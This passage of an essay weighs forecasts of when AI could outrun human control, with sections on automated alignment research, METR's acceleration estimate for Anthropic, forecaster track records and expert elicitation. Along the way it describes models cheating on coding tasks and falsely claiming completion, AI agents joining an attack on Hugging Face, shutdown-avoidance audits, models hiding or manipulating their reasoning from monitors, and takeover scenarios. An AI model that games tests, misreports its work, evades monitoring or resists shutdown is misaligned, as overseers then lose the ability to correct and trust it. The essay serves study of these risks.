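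The improvement varied a lot. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the winning methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception but only 26% for agreeing with false beliefs.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

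The test closest to Leike's plan used a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, while the version of Opus that Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. That is impressive, but the two models were close in capability, and Sonnet was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit used to measure its success. The experimenters didn't test whether the gains would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

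The same agents that speed up safety research can also speed up capability research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full control needs ten more years of research at today's pace and dangerous capability needs four. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous capability still arrives first, in about five months, and full control arrives in a year. The gap shrinks from six years to about seven months. In this example, control comes first only if AI speeds up safety research more than 2.5 times as much as capability research.

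Leike told Filan that this might happen because far fewer people work on safety than on capability, so the same amount of help makes a bigger difference there. If 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capability, adding 1,000 equally good AI researchers to each side makes the safety workforce 11 times larger and the capability workforce only twice as large. But a company would have to assign as many AI researchers to safety as to capability. If it divided them in proportion to its existing staff, both workforces would grow by the same factor.

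OpenAI's experience with its 20% promise is a warning, and so is a more recent episode. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on work with its Astra models. In one kind of training, this work's use of computing power fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Safety rules can slow one project without making more resources available for safety research.

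**Work that is hard to check.** Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important judgements in alignment have no such score. For example, somebody has to decide whether a model that is honest in tests will stay honest when it has real power. People may judge such questions badly, and agents trained to win their approval will then make the kinds of mistakes that people miss.

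Combining many studies is hard for a similar reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a model's hidden goal. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the goal, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistaken assumption.

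Bowkis and colleagues did not test this on a real alignment programme. They cite tests by AI companies in which models hid failure on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The argument concerns errors that are harder to detect than these, which are fairly easy to catch.

Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard-to-check tasks in 2025 and doesn't really know why. He thinks automated research can work around this because researchers can turn more questions into measurable ones, let agents try many ideas that a person with better judgement would skip, and have the agents repeat the most interesting results. He adds that such judgement takes up very little of his team's time. But a decision that takes an afternoon, such as whether the evidence is good enough to release a model, can matter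 more than months of coding.

### When a failure could be final

One argument for a long timeline is that once a system can prevent people from correcting it, the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but a method that works on those may fail on a system that understands the method and can resist it.

This argument suggests that researchers need to be able to predict how a model will behave in situations they can't safely test, but it doesn't imply any particular number of years for achieving full control. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, and that researchers probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

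Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, disputes that the first attempt has to succeed. Transformer quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Models have improved in small steps, so he doesn't expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers can also train small models to misbehave on purpose and practise fixing them.

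Anthropic's record in 2025 supports him. Early that year Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about misbehaviour in new models. By November Anthropic's models were scoring much better on its audits, and fairly simple additions to their training had nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour that had worried him. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Greenblatt, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

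Small steps help only if people have time to learn from each one, and errors can accumulate over many steps. If developers judge each new generation correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that they judge all ten of ten generations correctly is about 60%. They may catch a mistake before it does serious harm, as OpenAI did in July. But the agents in that incident were not trying to stay hidden from people for long. A system that was trying to stay hidden for long would avoid the small failures that people could learn from.

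### How would anyone know?

OpenAI's 2023 standard, convincing the research community, would be hard to apply today because experts disagree about the same models. Leike anticipated this problem when he told Filan that he worried less about systems being badly aligned than about nobody knowing how aligned they were. He thought a developer wouldn't deploy a system that everyone agreed was unsafe. He was more afraid of a case in which most people thought the system was probably fine and a few experts were still quite worried. A developer racing its competitors has an obvious reason to side with the majority.

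Leike considers an automated audit the best current measure. One AI puts the model into invented situations, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges what the model does. Leike calls this "very imperfect", partly because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In January he rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Anthropic's best model. Six months later, copies of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A good score for one generation is evidently little help in predicting how the next will behave in a large group.

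Even if experts disagree about a particular model, they and the developers could agree in advance on results that would count as progress, before a company had a finished model to sell. Several kinds of evidence would suggest that the control date was getting closer:

- **Finding planted goals.** One team would train models to hide a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase, and another team would have to identify them. The method would need to raise few false alarms and keep working when the model was more capable than the people and AI systems examining it. A working "MRI" for AI should pass this test.
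- **Predicting behaviour.** Before a new model was released, researchers would publish predictions of how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Several generations without a serious surprise would count in their favour, and another incident like July's would count against them.
- **Methods that carry over.** A technique developed on small models would work on a frontier model without being redesigned, which the best method from Anthropic's April experiment did not.
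- **Reliable automated research.** Agents would reach the right conclusions on finished research projects whose results they had never seen, and would find errors that people had planted in a large collection of papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of both kinds.

Monitoring would also have to become more reliable as models improved. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning, the method it has mainly counted on to check alignment. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing it down.

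## How soon could AI outrun human control, and have such forecasts been right?

Forecasts of when AI could outrun human control now range from 2027 to the 2040s and beyond. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they predict different milestones. Nobody knows how to recognise the moment when control could be lost, so forecasters predict something easier to describe.

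### Which milestone matters

Forecasters often use the automation of AI research as a milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. People might still be able to switch off such a system, but it could soon build another that they couldn't switch off.

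The group also forecasts a later milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. An AI would not need to be that capable to escape control. One good at hacking, deceiving monitors and copying itself might resist correction even if it were bad at legal work.

In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Such a date depends on the defenders as well as the AI, because a careful company might control a system that a careless one could not.

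Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast for tasks was also unstable over time, as a similar survey a year earlier had given a 50% date of 2060.

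### Twice the speed at Anthropic

The evidence that has changed forecasts most in recent months comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

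Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

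METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the true ratio is 1.9, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If the ratio is 1.4, it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and if the ratio is 1.1, AI's contribution is barely noticeable.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

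Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to keep technical details secret, but it means that evidence people need to judge how dangerous the competition has become is being withheld because of that competition. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety, which could have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

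Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also acknowledges that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

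Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

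### From twice as fast to within a year

In a personal essay, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress is a bigger achievement than it sounds. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let $a$ be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. To double the total, developers have to improve their methods faster by a factor of

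$$1+\frac{1}{a}.$$

That is 3 if methods supplied half the earlier progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so thinking three times as fast doesn't triple the rate of discovery. If thinking and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra puts the required speed-up at four to nine times. It then has to keep growing because researchers make the easy discoveries first, which brings the estimate for today to roughly ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

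The match is less impressive than it looks. If researchers' work matters twice as much as experiments, a 2.5-fold improvement in methods requires only a fourfold speed-up in that work. If it matters half as much as experiments, the same improvement requires about a sixteenfold speed-up. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up on average. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares this with a METR study, published in February, that measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because the people who expected AI to help most were less willing to take part.

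How soon a doubling leads to something dangerous depends on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. Suppose that Anthropic made two years of progress at the old pace in the past year, and that a dangerous system is another ten such years away, or five more steps of that size. If each step takes half as long as the last, all five take just under a year. If each takes as long as the last, they take five years. If discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, and each step takes 20% longer, they take about nine. (These numbers are invented, but most current forecasts differ over the same question.)

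Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the company redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report within five days. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

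They used several methods. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and doing the same with employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their own model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. These dates roughly agree, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them rely on data from the same company.

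This was a sharp change from August, when Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts for a less demanding milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070 or never. Under their most aggressive model, the acceleration that METR then reported had less than a 4% chance. They were right to revise their forecasts substantially after such a surprise. But a surprising measurement with a wide margin of error is more likely than usual to be wrong, and they describe their analysis as quick and preliminary.

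The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI has solved hundreds of important problems by persistently combining known ideas, even though, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues, there is little evidence that it can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and can find out by trying it. The analogy is good for small experiments but weaker for the largest training runs, which are far too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

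Patel still thinks AI systems lack a basic ability to learn on the job (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*), so he doesn't expect a model like today's to take over office work. His forecast depends on AI first automating its own development and then overcoming such weaknesses.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026) on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed amount of computing power, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify much confidence that this loop would run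 for long. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
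| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano, November | AI could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Amodei, September | Agents could take over the internet | Possible in 6–12 months |

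Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would object that the table leaves out institutions, which they expect to determine how quickly AI has effects. But slow adoption elsewhere may not delay the automation of AI research much, since frontier companies use their own models immediately. Kapoor and colleagues also see a gap between easily checked and open-ended work, which challenges the early dates more directly. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks, and nobody knows whether AI is improving as quickly at deciding which research is worth doing.

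### What larger groups expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests). Participants made forecasts alone, then tried to persuade one another in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

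The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave higher figures, with a median of 5%, though for a broader outcome that included permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Among those asked specifically about this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes combined, so either the wording reminded people of a danger they had overlooked or they had no settled opinion.

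In 2025 the institute began a new panel of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, who regularly answer new questions. In the panel's first year, the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI would advance fast enough by 2030 to outperform any software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. That estimate looks low as of November 2026. The panel also answered many questions with much nearer dates, so some of its other forecasts can already be checked.

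### Forecasters who were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own as a panel member, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that when a chief executive promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

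| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
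| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted a result almost three decades too late, and it came less than two years after the survey. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

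Todd attributes his own forecasting errors to two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its earlier pace. He also misread benchmark scores. On a typical test, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so slow early gains make a model look further from a very high score than it is.

Although some forecasts were too slow, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The lack of such effects supports the view that institutions will adapt slowly.

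The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias when it checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

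*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model reached 74.5%. By August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of what they had predicted. These are good results for a forecast of such rapid progress, though its authors did the grading.

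Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027. Revising this often shows that a forecaster is paying attention to evidence, but someone who relied on one of these dates to plan several years of safety research would have had to change the plan twice in eight months.

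### Forecasters who were too early

AI has a long history of premature forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Stuart Armstrong, who later helped create the racing model in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined this record with Kaj Sotala in 2012, collecting 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it in 15 to 25 years, whether they were writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, and recent ones much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people tend to predict AI just in time to benefit from it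 themselves.

Today's short forecasts don't fit the pattern of predicting 15 to 25 years ahead. Someone who predicts automated AI research in 2027 will soon look wrong if it doesn't happen. Making a forecast that can be checked so soon is more honest, but the forecast may still be wrong.

Recent forecasts have failed in this direction too. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and found only one correct, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site chooses especially high-profile predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of the misses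 were also close. Claude, for example, was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026.

These failures are compatible with Todd's findings. Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would do well on tests, while several of the boldest predictions overestimated how quickly it would take over whole jobs. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals change slowly. Automating AI research also means taking over a whole job, but AI companies are eager to hand it over and can measure much of the result, as they can with tests.

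### Forecasts nobody has scored

People have scored forecasts only about benchmarks, revenue and particular achievements. Nobody has scored a forecast of human extinction, and nobody would be alive to score one that came true. People who are good at predicting test scores may not be good at predicting extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its tournament, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

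Forecasts of loss of control are a little easier to check, because some have dates. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose Christiano gives a one in three chance that an AI able to overthrow a government will exist by November 2027, and a sceptic gives 3%. If no such AI exists by then, the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.5, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 97% chance and Christiano gave it 67%. If one does exist, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of 11.

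It may also be hard to tell whether AI can already outrun human control. A system could be able to resist correction but never try, or a company could discover the ability in an unreleased model and keep it secret. Many of the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so forecasters could blame a slowdown if the predicted date passes without incident. For that excuse to hold, the slowdown would have to be much larger than any so far. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

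Forecasts of the steps before a loss of control are easier to check. METR could measure Anthropic's rate of progress again in 2027, ideally with fewer redactions. Anthropic also reports the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which Patel says rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

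## How much weight should expert forecasts carry?

Nobody has ever achieved full control of an AI more capable than people, so nobody knows from experience how long it takes. Forecasters have to reason from other knowledge, which depends on their profession.

| Group | What they know best | When they learn they were wrong | Who joins | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How developers build and train models | Within days for experiments, seldom for forecasts | People who want to build AI | Often large, through jobs and shares |
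| Safety researchers | How control methods work and fail | Quickly for today's models, not yet for stronger ones | Often people who were already worried | Jobs and grants depend on concern about AI |
| Company leaders | Unreleased models, budgets and plans | Within months for products | People who think AI is worth building despite the risk | Enormous |
| Professional forecasters | How to weigh evidence and past frequencies | Usually within a year or so | People with good short-term records | Small |
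| Historians of technology | How earlier inventions spread and failed | Rarely, because they seldom make forecasts | People interested in the past | Small |

Company leaders have the best information, but also the most to gain from being believed. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". The leaders' forecasts still deserve some weight, since Todd found them only slightly too optimistic about capability. But they have hardly any record of forecasting progress in controlling AI, and OpenAI's four-year target for aligning superintelligence is a poor early example.

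Safety researchers have thought most about how to control AI, but many chose the field because they already expected AI to be dangerous. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Ignorance may make them complacent, or worried people may simply read more about safety, in which case their greater knowledge doesn't show that they are right.

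Historians can supply comparisons for AI, but the estimate depends on which ones are chosen. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and ran a controlled chain reaction four years later, well before anyone had a bomb. Aircraft took decades to become safe enough for ordinary passengers. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they suggest very different estimates of how long it would take to make AI controllable.

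An expert's reputation doesn't settle how much weight their forecasts should carry either. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes research in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched experience and publications, but not the accuracy of the experts' judgements.

### When experience deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as commanders of fire crews. They compared their evidence in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust if the situation is regular enough to predict and the person has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities.

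Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, because they had cared for many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Kahneman's early job interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army did not meet the conditions. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He still felt just as sure about the next candidate, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

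People who forecast when researchers will be able to control AI can't learn from repeated feedback, because that will happen only once, and the systems to be controlled change every few months. Safety researchers do get quick feedback on narrower questions, such as whether a change in training will stop a model from lying. Their intuition about the next experiment may be very good, but predicting when the whole problem will be solved is a different skill.

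For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, and their accuracy was close to chance for events about five years away. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock found that some people, known as superforecasters, predict world events unusually well, and that practice and teamwork help. But most of the tournament questions had answers within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

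Tetlock also helped run the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On those 38, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events, which suit such rules. Forecasters can estimate the capability date by extending a trend, as Lifland and colleagues do, but they have no comparable trend for control because there is no agreed measure of how close researchers are to achieving it.

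### Ways to combine forecasts

In the same tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove errors they all share, and AI experts may share some because they read many of the same papers.

When experts disagree by a factor of hundreds, the combined forecast also depends on which average is used. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is 10%. Converting both to odds and taking the geometric mean gives 1.6%. The ordinary average stays high as long as anyone is very worried, while the geometric mean also gives weight to how strongly the sceptic rules the danger out.

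The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown they know the limits of their knowledge. The analyst gives each expert test questions from the expert's own field, using questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

If an expert's ranges really are 90% reliable, about one true value in ten should fall outside them. Over ten questions, such an expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Cooke's method uses probabilities of this kind to score statistical accuracy. It multiplies that score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by giving ranges too wide to be informative. Experts who fall below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight.

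Performance weighting, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions, gave all the weight to two of the nine experts in a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that only 87 of 320 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. When they set weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

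Cooke has an interest in the method's success, and some of the early evidence for it was weaker. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that an earlier comparison scored Cooke's method using the method's own formula and the same questions that had set the experts' weights. The later checks used separate questions, which resolves much of that problem. But it is still risky to rely on one or two experts chosen by their answers to a few test questions. In simulations with eight experts, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the method put nearly all the weight on one or two of them.

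Suitable test questions for weighting AI experts by their accuracy are hard to find. Colson and Cooke say test questions should closely resemble the question of interest. Questions about benchmark scores are easy to write, but accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on extinction, so weighting forecasters by that accuracy would not show which side to believe. It would be better to ask questions about control, such as whether a method that removes deception from one model will still work on the next. Even then, Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The control date depends partly on how much companies spend on safety.

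In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. A newer version called IDEA adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates and doesn't require the experts to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate AI risks.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested IDEA on questions about world events in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Most participants became more accurate after the discussion, and those who contributed more were more accurate overall. The study had no group that answered twice without talking, so a second attempt might have helped by itself. A group can also come to agree without becoming more accurate, and nobody could tell whether that had happened with a forecast of the control date.

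### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and people in the wider effective altruism movement recommended the worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

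At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Part of this small convergence came from outside events rather than argument. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

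The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. It would not have counted AI permanently taking power but leaving billions of people alive, so neither figure covers all of existential risk.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Most predictions about the near future don't explain it either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average, weighted by how likely each answer was.

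The groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought AI would almost certainly exceed human performance at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or other very severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

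Their disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. No event before 2030 could show which starting point is better, but the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned. The attack on Hugging Face was partly such a demonstration, and asking the same 22 people again would show whether it had that effect.

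### How the question changes the answer

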